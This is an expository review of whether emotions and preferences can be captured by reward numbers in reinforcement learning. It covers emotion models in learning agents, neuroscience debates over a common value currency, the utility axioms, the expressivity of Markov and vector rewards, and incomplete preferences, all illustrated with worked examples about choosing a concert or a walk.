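The numbers exist in a reinforcement learner, and several theories match them with emotions. *Emotions as Computations* (Emanuel and Eldar, 2023) reviews research on the causes and effects of different emotions, and proposes that each pair of opposite emotions belongs to one kind of computation. The examples in the table apply this scheme to the free evening.

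| Computation | Emotions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating an outcome | Pleasure and pain | The music sounds good |
| Learning to predict outcomes | Happiness and sadness | Recent concerts have been better than expected |
| Judging one's own actions | Contentment and frustration | An hour of queueing has achieved nothing |
| Judging other people's actions | Gratitude and anger | A friend gives up a ticket |
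| Planning to obtain something uncertain | Desire and hope | There may still be seats |
| Planning to avoid something uncertain | Fear and anxiety | The last train may leave early |

The scheme predicts that these feelings can occur separately. Someone who hears exactly the concert they expected should feel pleasure without becoming happier, since they have nothing new to learn about how good concerts are. The scheme also helps explain how someone can feel an urge to eat a snack they know will worsen their mood. It attributes the urge to planning and the later mood to learned predictions, so a learner could have both at once.

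Joost Broekens instead relates all emotions to one quantity, the prediction error

δ = r + γV′ − V

where V and V′ are the learned values of the previous situation and the new one. Joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear come from anticipating such errors. Suppose an outdoor concert is worth 8, has a three in four chance of going ahead and leaves the person with nothing if rain stops it. The evening's learned value is then 6. If the organisers confirm the concert, the value rises to 8 and the error, ignoring discounting, is 2, which the person feels as joy. If they cancel, the error is −6. Before any news, thinking about the first possibility brings hope and thinking about the second brings fear.

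On this theory, joy should fade as good things become expected. The balance between hope and fear is less clear. If the person weighted each imagined error by its probability, hope would come to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and fear to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The two are always equal when the learned value is correct, because the average error is then zero. To explain why one person looks forward to the concert while another dreads the weather forecast, the theory also needs a rule for which possible futures each person dwells on.

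Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers on emotions in reward-based learners. They point out that emotions can persist after learning has finished if a modeller ties them to the learned values or to the probabilities of moving between situations. Joy that consists of prediction errors cannot persist once the world has become fully predictable. Someone who still enjoys looking forward to the same concert after years of going would therefore be evidence for tying anticipation to value rather than to error alone.

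*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) computes an emotional signal that is meant to show human teachers when a robot is learning, because people often assume that a robot that keeps failing has learned nothing. The signal, called Insight, is the average size of the robot's last five prediction errors, ignoring their signs. Errors of 0, 0.5, 0, −1 and 0 give an Insight of 0.3. Pleasant and unpleasant surprises count equally, so Insight measures how much the robot is learning, not whether things are going well.

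Hilpert and colleagues tested it on a simulated cleaning robot that earned 0.5 for each patch of dirt and 1 for reaching the exit, and lost 1 for breaking a vase. Insight peaked well before the robot's rewards visibly improved, then declined as its behaviour settled. It stayed high near the vases because the robot had learned to avoid them, so it seldom went there and never finished correcting its estimates. The researchers compare this to trauma but say the word should not be taken literally, and they do not equate prediction errors with human emotion. They do not yet know whether teachers understand the signal.

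Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, start from a psychological theory by Agnes Moors, one of the paper's authors. An agent's feeling has two parts, one for how far it is from its goal and one for how likely its best action is to get it there:

A = A_D + A_R

A_D equals v, the importance of the goal, when the agent has reached the goal, and −v times the remaining distance when it hasn't. A_R is v times the probability that the best action will succeed. Suppose the agent wants to throw a six, the goal has an importance of 1, and the agent is at a distance of 5 until it throws one. Before it has a die, it feels −5. Once it can throw, A_R adds 1/6, which raises its feeling to about −4.83. A six brings it to 1, and any other number returns it to −5. In a second version, the distance depends on the number thrown, so a five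 feels better (−1) than a one (−5).

The model also predicts how feelings change on the way to a goal. An agent walks down a corridor where each step has a 10 per cent chance of dropping it into a trap. With five steps to go, its chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and with one step to go it is 90 per cent. An agent that knows about the trap therefore feels better as it advances, even if it takes no satisfaction in getting closer, and suddenly feels worse if it falls in.

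The size of these effects depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. In the dice example, distance runs from 0 to 5 and probability from 0 to 1, so being allowed to throw removes only 3 per cent of the agent's bad feeling. If distance also ran from 0 to 1, being allowed to throw would remove 17 per cent, taking the feeling from −1 to −0.83. The theory does not specify which unit to use. A programmer faces the same difficulty in deciding how many points "a lot" should be worth, and only data on people's feelings could settle the choice. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet collected any, and their agent does not learn.

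### The case for a common currency in the brain

If the brain places every option on a single scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency, feelings could have numbers behind them even when nobody asks for a number. The argument for such a scale starts from the fact that people choose between unlike goods, such as food, money and an evening with friends. It is hard to see how they could trade these off without a common measure.

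The best-known experiments let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey takes one drop of apple juice as often as two drops of orange juice, one drop of apple is worth two of orange, and the researchers can express every offer in the same unit. They then look for brain cells whose activity follows these values. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* recounts that they found different groups of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. One group follows the value of a juice on offer, another which juice the monkey chooses, and a third the value of the chosen juice. A circuit that makes decisions by comparing values would need signals of these kinds.

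In people, the evidence that the brain values different goods on a common scale comes mainly from brain scans. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher are among the idea's best-known advocates, and Sripada (2026) reviews the evidence in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of money, food, attractive faces and social rewards. It also predicts how people will trade some of these goods for others.

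Neural activity that rises with value may not represent value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that overlapping responses to different goods are consistent with a common currency but do not prove it. Better rewards are also more salient, meaning they attract more attention and arouse people more. Punishments can separate value from salience, because a severe punishment has very low value and very high salience.

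Interfering with the brain gives stronger evidence, but the results conflict. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, electrical stimulation experiments have shown that the values of offers in the orbitofrontal cortex help to cause choices. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the inner part of this region in rats, and the rats' choices between goods did not change. The researchers had earlier switched off the outer part, also without effect. Switching off the inner part did disrupt the same rats in another task known to depend on it, so the method worked. Differences between species or tasks could explain the conflict. Stimulation could also disturb a choice by adding a misleading signal to a region that the animal doesn't need to make the choice.

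### Choosing without a stored value

Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) argues that the brain may be able to calculate economic values when it has to, but does not normally use them to choose. Someone offered an orange or a car can see which one they need without working out what either is worth.

Hayden and Niv distinguish the economic value of a thing from the learned value in a reinforcement learner. Economic value is the worth of one item, such as an apple, on a scale that applies to all goods and whose amounts are meaningful. It therefore corresponds to the reward r, not to the learned value V, which covers all expected future rewards. The two are easy to confuse because adding rewards from food and friendship to get V seems to require that both already be in one currency. Hayden and Niv accept this requirement, but note that the rewards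 need not be consistent in the way economists expect values to be.

The case against economic values in the brain rests partly on how cells respond to alternatives. In Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz's experiment, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a record of which option the animal prefers than a measure of what each one is worth. Most cells in the region studied show no relationship with value, and of the rest, some become more active as value rises and others less active. Even if cells only identified which of an experiment's three or four rewards was present, the activity of some would follow the order of value by chance.

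Defenders can answer the first point. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how cells that represent offers adjust to the range of values available. A cell that uses its full range of activity for offers worth 0 to 2 will respond a fifth as steeply when offers run from 0 to 10. Without a correction elsewhere in the brain, this adjustment should bias animals' choices when the range changes. Their preferences stay the same, so the decision circuit must correct for it. The cells may therefore represent amounts after all, but reading an amount from a cell's activity would require knowing the range.

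Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. If cells represent amounts, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 millilitres. The combination has to be new to the animal, which could otherwise have learned to recognise it as a separate reward. They knew of no experiment that had run this test.

They also suggest how an animal or machine could do without values. Instead of estimating what each option is worth, it can learn a policy directly. A simple method of this kind gives each action a weight h and, like the softmax rule, makes each action's probability proportional to e^h. The weights for the concert and the walk, h_c and h_w, both start at 0, so the two probabilities, P_c and P_w, are both 0.5. The agent picks an action, receives a reward r and changes the weights. If it chose the concert, the changes are

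h_c ← h_c + αr(1 − P_c)

h_w ← h_w − αrP_w

where α is the step size. This is one step of a policy-gradient method, so called because on average it moves the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. With α at 0.1 and a reward of 6, h_c becomes 0.3 and h_w becomes −0.3. The probability of choosing the concert rises from 50 to 65 per cent, and the agent can forget the 6. Had the reward been 3, the probability would have risen only to 57 per cent.

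The reward in this example is numerical and its size matters, but neither 0.3 nor −0.3 is an estimate of what an option is worth. If the agent had gone for a walk and received 5, the same method would have lowered h_c by 0.25. Since both choices are equally likely at the start, h_c rises by an average of 0.025 on the first evening. As long as concerts bring more reward, the gap between the weights tends to keep growing, but more and more slowly. It is much larger after a thousand evenings than after ten, even if the difference in reward is always 1. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better a concert is than a walk.

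In the related actor-critic method, the part of the agent called the critic does store a learned value, but only for the situation as a whole. If the critic's value for a free evening is 5.5 and the concert brings 6, the prediction error of 0.5 replaces r in the update. The other part, the actor, stores only tendencies to act. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's weights may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights favor one of the two best actions, but no longer show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

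Some experiments suggest that people learn this way. In a study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what each would have paid. Their choices and brain signals fitted a rule that, like the update above, raises one option while lowering the other. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options paid more often and, separately, which of two others cost them money less often. When people later chose between the worse of the paying options and the better of the costly ones, they tended to take the costly one. That is the wrong choice, but someone who had learned only which option to favour in each pair would make it. A learner that stored each option's value relative to the other in its pair would make the same mistake, so this result is stronger evidence against absolute values than against stored values in general.

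### What defenders of value reply

Sripada replies that policy-gradient methods also use a common currency, but the agent needs it only for learning, not for choosing. When the agent updates its weights, one number determines how far they move, whether the reward came from food or from safety. Sripada adds that the finished policy contains information about value, because it shows which actions maximise expected reward.

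The first reply is right about the algorithm. The second does its own case more harm than good, since a policy that shows only which action is best contains no information about amounts. The algorithm also doesn't show what happens in people. A programmer gives the learner a single reward, but part of the dispute is whether the brain combines the pleasures of music and fresh air into one number. Even if it does, that number would apply to the enjoyment of the concert, and the inclination beforehand could still be only a tendency to go.

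The two sides also disagree about heuristics, simple rules that let people choose without adding everything up. Hayden and Niv compare them to the way a swarm of bees picks a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 respects, but each scout checks only three or four, and does so badly. Good sites attract more followers, so the swarm tends to choose well although no bee knows the overall value of any site. An observer could still find signals in the swarm that correlate with value.

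Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, had objected to an earlier version of this argument, by Hayden and a co-author. Their heuristic picks the feature on which the options differ most and chooses by that feature alone. This works for amounts and probabilities, but apple flavour is neither more nor less than orange flavour, so the heuristic can't be used to measure how much two juices differ in flavour. Padoa-Schioppa concludes that only a subjective value can decide between them. The objection is a good one against that heuristic, but a policy-gradient learner could come to favour one juice by trying both.

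Sripada accepts that people who use a heuristic don't choose directly by value. But he argues that they learn which heuristic to use from how well each has worked before, weighing accuracy against time and effort. Value would then affect their decisions indirectly, by guiding which strategy they use. In four learning tasks, a model of this kind predicted people's strategies better than simpler alternatives.

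A number could also exist only while someone is deciding. Suppose an employer likes two candidates equally, A for personality and B for work ethic. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A takes choices mainly from A, which a fixed value for each candidate would not explain. Sripada explains it with a model in which the employer's attention moves at random between the two qualities, and each candidate gains or loses points in comparison with the others. When attention falls on personality, A and the newcomer both gain points and split the wins, while B still wins whenever attention stays on work ethic. The points put the candidates on a common scale, but they did not exist before the employer began comparing them, so this is one way people could construct a preference as they choose.

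Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that different qualities can always be combined into a single number, even a temporary one. They imagine two applicants for a university post, one better at research and the other at teaching. The applicants can be compared on each quality, but Walasek and Brown see no common scale on which a 22-point lead in research could outweigh a 3-point lead in teaching. People would have to decide which quality matters today, or rely on how the applicants rank.

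New combinations are the hardest test for accounts of choice without values. A monkey that treats one drop of apple juice as equal to two of orange can choose sensibly between three drops of apple and five of orange. If it relied on a separate habit for each pair of offers, it would need experience of every pair. A policy that handles all pairs must weigh one juice against the other, and the mechanism that does this would be hard to distinguish from a value. Someone who has spent years choosing between concerts and walks may need only a habit to do so, but their first invitation to go sailing would be more informative because they have no habit for it.

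## What a single reward number assumes about preferences

Critics of scalar reward, which is reward in the form of a single number, can put their case as an argument with three premises:

1. An agent that maximises expected return ranks every prospect against every other.
2. Any such ranking obeys certain axioms.
3. Affective evaluations break some of those axioms.

If all three are true, no reward function represents those evaluations faithfully. A faithful one would reproduce every preference, every case of equal liking, and every case in which the person has no preference at all.

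The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences the hypothesis is true of, without affirming or refuting it as a whole. Their conditions show where feelings might not fit.

The first premise has one exception. Expected returns are numbers, so normally one is larger or the two are equal. But if a task never ends and later rewards count in full, there may be no final total. Bowling and colleagues therefore rank one policy at least as high as another if its running total is at least as large from some point on. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and another earns 0, 1, −1, 1, with both continuing to alternate. Their running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1, so neither stays ahead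 and the rule doesn't rank them. This exception can't represent an unresolved feeling about a concert and a walk, because each evening ends and so has a final total.

### The utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among gambles match the expected values of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. So the second premise is a theorem, and the dispute is about the third. Bowling and colleagues add a condition on time, which the table also includes. "Untested" means that feelings of this kind are compatible with the condition but don't show whether the person meets it.

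| Condition | What it requires | Coarse feelings | Fluctuating feelings | Conflicting feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or likes both equally | Untested for many gambles | Untested | Violate it if the person has no overall preference |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Violate it when differences are too small to notice | Untested | Can violate it |
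| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, keeps their order | Can violate it | Untested | Can violate it |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Untested | Untested | Violate it if one feeling always comes first |
| Condition on time | An earlier step may shrink a later preference by a fixed factor but not reverse it | Untested | Violate it if the earlier step causes the change | Violate it if the person wants variety |

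Changes in preference over time don't test the first four axioms, because those axioms apply to one set of preferences at a time. Someone who prefers the concert on Monday and the walk on Tuesday has two sets of preferences, and each may satisfy all four axioms, but no single utility function fits both days.

Luce showed that indifference between cups of coffee that differ by a few grains of sugar is not transitive. Conflicting feelings can even produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose someone compares an open-air concert, a film and a walk by excitement, comfort and fresh air, and prefers whichever option wins on two of the three. The order is concert, film, walk for excitement; film, walk, concert for comfort; and walk, concert, film for fresh air. The concert then beats the film, the film beats the walk, and the walk beats the concert. But feelings may seldom produce such cycles, since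 people's comparisons of disgusting pictures were almost perfectly transitive.

Independence requires that someone who prefers a concert to a walk also prefer a chance of the concert to an equal chance of the walk, if losing either draw means seeing a film. Someone with coarse preferences may violate this requirement. Suppose the concert is worth 0.3 more than the walk to a person who notices only differences in expected value above 0.1. They prefer the concert to the walk, but if each draw has a one-in-five chance of winning, the draws differ by only 0.06 and the person has no preference between them.

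Disappointment can also violate independence. Suppose the losers of a draw see a film instead. Someone may prefer a concert to a walk but enter the draw for the walk, because the film would feel worse after missing the concert. A defender of the axiom can treat "a film after missing a concert" as a separate outcome with a lower utility. But then the reward for the film depends on what else could have happened, so an agent that sees only the film can't calculate it.

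Independence also fails when someone wants to maximize one feeling while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, adapted here to a choice between two evenings. A concert gives 1 point of enjoyment and −1 of rest, and staying in gives 0 of enjoyment and 1 of rest. Someone wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that rest doesn't average below 0. They prefer a coin toss between the two evenings to a certain concert, because the certain concert breaks the limit. If each option is then mixed half and half with staying in, the coin toss becomes a one-in-four chance of a concert and the certain concert becomes a one-in-two chance. Both now respect the limit, and the one-in-two chance brings more enjoyment, so the preference reverses.

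Continuity requires that some chance of winning make the ticket exactly as good as the walk. Someone who judges coarsely may have such a break-even point without being able to name it. Continuity fails if someone ranks evenings by safety and uses enjoyment only to break ties, because then no chance of a more enjoyable evening makes up for even the slightest extra danger.

Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. Someone may misjudge a gamble and still have a goal that satisfies every axiom. This is a fair defence for a designer who wants to know what people would endorse on reflection, but it helps less when the reward should represent the feelings themselves.

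### A condition on time

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms may still require a reward that depends on everything that has happened. Under the axioms, each whole history has a utility, and the reward for the latest step can always be the amount by which that step raised the utility. But an agent that learned from such rewards would have to remember its entire past. Reinforcement learners normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

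The extra condition, temporal γ-indifference, guarantees that a Markov reward exists. Let t be a single step, such as a bus ride, and let tA mean that step followed by A. In terms of utility, the condition is

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues state it without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. If γ(t) is 1, for example, the person is indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either a bus ride followed by a concert or a walk straight away, and the other gives either a bus ride followed by a walk or a concert straight away. The bus ride is equally likely in both, and the person doesn't mind which evening it delays.

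If B is an empty history with a utility of 0, the equation becomes

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

where the reward r(t) is the utility of the step alone. This is the familiar discounted return, and Bowling and colleagues prove that it represents a preference if and only if the preference meets all five conditions.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a condition that is easier to grasp, memorylessness, which means that the past makes no difference to how someone ranks what could come next. Together with the four axioms, this gives the same equation, but with any positive multiplier allowed in place of γ(t). For instance, good company might increase a concert's lead in value over a walk by half. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the return is a plain sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that their condition becomes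 equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upwards, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1.

None of these versions allows an earlier step to reverse a later preference, but a tiring day or a taste for variety can do that. Suppose someone with a free weekend wants one concert and one walk, in either order. A reward that depends only on the day and the activity has four values, c₁ and w₁ for a concert or walk on Saturday and c₂ and w₂ for the same activities on Sunday. Each mixed weekend must have a higher total than each weekend with the same activity twice, so the two mixed totals must add up to more than the other two. But both pairs add up to c₁ + w₁ + c₂ + w₂, so no such reward can represent this preference.

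In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show that the difficulty is general. They consider three ways to specify a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, and ranking sequences of events. Each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and has to go all the way round in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its current square. A reward that made both circuits optimal would also make it optimal to turn back halfway.

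They also give a method that uses linear programming, as MACBETH does, to find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. In tests on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

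The method needs rewards that can take any value. If they can take only a limited set of values, finding suitable rewards becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Restricting rewards to a few grades to match a coarse judgement could therefore make suitable rewards harder to find.

Some preferences concern events that never happen. A person may care that a friend would have helped in an emergency, even if no emergency arises. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies are compared only by the histories they produce.

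The usual reply to the other examples is to enlarge the state, which is the description of the situation that the reward can depend on. If Sunday's state records what the person did on Saturday, a reward of one point for doing something different is enough. If the state includes tiredness, the reward can also account for the reversal after a tiring day.

Adding facts to the agent's state works well when the relevant facts are few and measurable. A record of which of three activities someone did each evening for a week has 3⁷, or 2,187, possible versions, and the agent may have to learn about each separately. Mood is harder to include because an agent usually has to infer it from reports that may be coarse or noisy. A larger state also can't supply a missing preference. Someone may be rested, remember the whole week and still be unable to say which evening they would rather have.

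### Equal liking or no preference

Completeness lets someone be indifferent between two options, such as an apple and a banana, but it doesn't let them leave the two unranked. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Luce published a version of the test for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

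Suppose a person can't choose between a concert and a walk. Then a friend offers them a free drink at the concert, and they definitely want the drink. If they had liked the two evenings equally, the drink would make them choose the concert. So if they still can't choose, they didn't like the two equally.

A single reward function can't reproduce this pattern. It must give both evenings the same number so that neither ranks higher. The drink then raises the concert above the walk, however little reward it adds.

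The test is less decisive when feelings are coarse. Suppose the concert is worth 2, the drink adds 0.6 to it, the walk is worth 2.3, and the person notices only differences above 0.5. They notice the difference the drink makes to the concert, but not the difference between the walk and either version of the concert, which is only 0.3. They therefore appear to have no preference between the walk and the concert, even though each option has an ordinary number.

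Suppose the person also gets a better seat, which adds another noticeable amount. The concert has now risen by more than two thresholds. The walk was within one threshold of the original concert, so the improved concert must be noticeably better than the walk. If the person still can't say which is better, a fixed threshold isn't the explanation. The person must also be free to answer "neither", because a forced choice can make a missing preference look like noise.

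The philosopher Ruth Chang describes three common explanations for such cases in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). One option may be better, or both may be equally good, but no one can tell. The options may be impossible to compare, because it is false that either is better and false that they are equal. Or "better than" may be vague, like "bald", with borderline cases in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the test can't distinguish vagueness from incomparability.

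Ignorance is a natural explanation when someone is choosing a career, because nobody knows how the careers will turn out. It is a less natural explanation for a present feeling, though people may be wrong about how much they will enjoy an evening. Vagueness fits coarse feelings well, because "a bit more" has no sharp boundary.

Chang proposes a fourth explanation, that two options may be on a par. Such options are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Chang's examples include choosing between a Sunday afternoon at a museum and one in the woods, and judging whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. To show that the two artists are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable to him. If a small difference in a single respect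 can't make comparable people incomparable, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. If so, it exploits the vagueness of "comparable". This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that a single reward number is enough. One number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another, so it can't represent parity or a borderline case.

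Elizabeth Anderson doubts that people always have reason to compare options overall. She suggests that it makes sense to leave room for whims and moods on a leisurely Sunday afternoon. Chang replies that few choices are like this. But choosing how to spend a free evening is one of them, so the exception matters more for everyday feelings than for a general theory of rational choice.

Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. Someone may then prefer the concert one week and the walk the next without being mistaken either time. Their preference may be complete each week, even though neither evening is better than the other.

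Mixed feelings violate completeness only if the person has no preference once they have taken everything into account. A person can be excited and anxious about the same concert and still be sure they want to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream and takes two scoops of it instead of one of chocolate. They may still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla doesn't replace it.

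### A set of utility functions

A theory of utility can do without completeness if it uses more than one utility function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep the other standard axioms and show that a set of functions then represents the preferences. With a set of functions U, the person finds prospect p at least as good as prospect q exactly when

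Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o) for every u in U

where p(o) and q(o) are the probabilities of outcome o. If the functions disagree about which prospect is better, the person has no preference between the two.

For example, one function could stand for the person's love of music and the other for their love of fresh air:

| Option | Music function | Fresh-air function |
|---|---|---|
| Concert with a drink | 1.05 | 0.65 |
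| Concert | 1 | 0.6 |
| Walk | 0.6 | 1 |
| Staying in | 0 | 0 |

Both functions rank the concert and the walk above staying in, and the concert with a drink above the plain concert. They rank the walk differently against either version of the concert, which is the pattern the small-improvement test reveals. Improving the concert by 0.5 would produce a preference for it over the walk, because both functions would then rank it higher.

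A set can also represent coarse answers. If the person's words place the walk between 0.5 and 0.9 on the scale from staying in to the concert, the set can contain a function for each value in that range. Every function then ranks a 40 per cent ticket below the walk and a 95 per cent ticket above it, but some rank a 70 per cent ticket above the walk and others rank it below. This may be because the person has no preference between that ticket and the walk, or because their words were too rough to convey the preference they have. A learner should ask further questions in the second case, but in the first there is no preference to discover.

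Giving each option a range of numbers loses information, though it looks simpler than using a set of functions. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, examines Joshua Gert's proposed rule that one option is better than another if its whole range lies above the other's. In the example, the range is 0.6 to 1 for the plain concert and 0.65 to 1.05 for the concert with a drink. Because these ranges overlap, the rule doesn't count the free drink as an improvement. The set of functions does count it as one, because it compares the two concerts on one function at a time. But the set can't show whether two options are on a par or incomparable, since the functions disagree in both cases.

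Caspar Hare uses a puzzle to examine how such a person should gamble. Suppose a coin toss determines what two envelopes contain. On heads, the first holds the concert with a drink and the second holds the walk. On tails, the first holds the walk with a drink and the second holds the plain concert. Whichever way the coin lands, the person has no preference between the contents. Hare nevertheless argues that they should take the first envelope, because it is certain to include a drink. The set of functions leads to the same choice. If a drink also adds 0.05 to the walk, the first envelope has an expected utility of 0.85 on both functions and the second has 0.8.

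### Filling the gap or keeping several rewards

A designer who needs a single reward can fill in the missing preferences, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that incomplete specifications can usually be completed in more than one way. Averaging the two functions, for example, adds a preference the person never expressed, and which one it adds depends on the weights. With equal weights, both evenings get 0.8, so the free drink always decides the choice. With a weight of 0.6 on music, the concert gets 0.84 and the walk 0.76, so the agent prefers the concert even without a drink.

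The agent's choices may still be acceptable. As long as both weights are positive, it will never choose an option if another is better on both functions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if the goal is only to make an agent follow one particular policy, a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other is always enough. A reward can therefore produce acceptable behaviour without representing the evaluations behind it. This matters most when a system acts for someone else, because once it has filled the gap in that person's preferences, it no longer has a reason to ask what they want.

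Another approach gives the agent several rewards at once, called a vector reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) sets a minimum total for each reward and accepts the policies that meet every minimum. In the weekend example, one reward could count concerts and the other walks, with a minimum of one each. Both mixed weekends would pass and the other two would fail, whereas no single Markov reward can rank both mixed weekends above the other two.

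Miura's example is an endless task in which the agent alternates between two states and must take a different action in each. The first action earns 0 on both rewards, and the second earns 1 on one reward and −1 on the other. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes the second action gets returns of 10 and −10. The two acceptable policies get about 5.3 and −5.3, or 4.7 and −4.7. Requiring returns of at least 2 and −8 therefore allows these two policies and excludes those that repeat either action forever.

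Miura proves that this works for any set of acceptable deterministic policies (ones that don't choose at random), as long as no acceptable policy has exactly the same consequences as an unacceptable one. It may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The minimums apply to expected totals, so an agent that is allowed to choose at random can meet them even if every outcome is unacceptable. For example, an agent that tosses a coin between two concerts and two walks averages one of each, which meets both minimums, but every weekend is one the person wanted to avoid.

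Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, argue for vector rewards in systems that have to balance several human values. Their opponents reply that one number can be a weighted sum of many goals, and Sutton once told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". But a weighted sum can rule out a compromise that the person would prefer. Suppose an indoor concert scores 10 for music and 0 for fresh air, a walk scores 0 and 10, and an open-air concert scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the open-air concert always gets 4 and the better of the other two gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the open-air concert, even if the person wants both music and fresh air.

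A single reward could express "some of each" if the designer adds up each score and rewards the agent only at the end. Vamplew and colleagues object that such rare rewards slow learning, and that the agent would need to know its separate scores to choose well along the way. An agent that receives the scores separately can learn from every step. It can also learn a range of policies for different trade-offs and switch between them as the person's feelings and priorities change, whereas an agent trained on one combined number would have to relearn.

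In the proposal by Vamplew and colleagues, the agent still combines the scores into one number before it acts. The way it combines them can change, but the resulting number ranks every pair of options. To preserve an incomplete preference, the agent would have to present the alternatives and let the person choose. Vamplew and colleagues also mention this option.

### Do incomplete preferences invite sure losses?

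If incomplete preferences are irrational, a designer may have good reason to correct them instead of representing them. One argument that they are irrational is that they expose people to sure losses. Suppose someone has a ticket for the concert with a drink. They have no preference between that and the walk, so they agree to swap. They also have no preference between the walk and the plain concert, so they swap again. They now have the same concert without the drink, which is worse on both utility functions. If they then pay a little to get the drink back, they have lost money to end up with the ticket and drink they started with.

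The loss occurs only if the person accepts swaps when they have no preference. Nien-hê Hsieh answers that the reasons for choosing an option can also be reasons to stay with it. Someone who keeps changing careers, for example, will have little success in them. Hsieh adds that choosing something can change what a person cares about. Chang argues that people can commit themselves to one of two options on a par and so create a new reason to keep it. Both answers fit choices about careers better than choices about how to spend an evening, since few people commit themselves to something like a walk in this way.

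John Broome's answer also applies to small choices. Someone who gives up the concert with a drink for the walk has, in effect, also chosen the walk over any worse version of that concert, so they should refuse the second swap. An agent can follow this rule by keeping a list of everything it has given up and refusing any offer that all its utility functions rank below something on the list. It may still swap the concert for the walk, but it can't end up with something worse than it had before.

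The rule requires memory, since an agent that started with the walk could accept the plain concert without losing anything. It also assumes that the person hasn't changed their mind. Broome sees nothing irrational in going back to a worse version of the concert if the person now rejects their earlier choice. Before refusing the second swap, an agent acting for someone with fluctuating feelings would have to find out whether they regret giving up the concert.

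## Learning from rewards that have an order but no amounts

People can often grade an evening as bad, fine or good even when they can't say how much better it was than another. Suppose walks are always fine, while open-air concerts are good in dry weather and bad in the rain, and it rains half the time. If bad, fine and good count as 0, 1 and 10, the average reward is 1 for a walk and 5 for a concert, so a reinforcement learner will choose concerts. If they count as 0, 1.5 and 2, which keeps the grades in the same order, the average reward is 1.5 for a walk and 1 for a concert, so it will choose walks.

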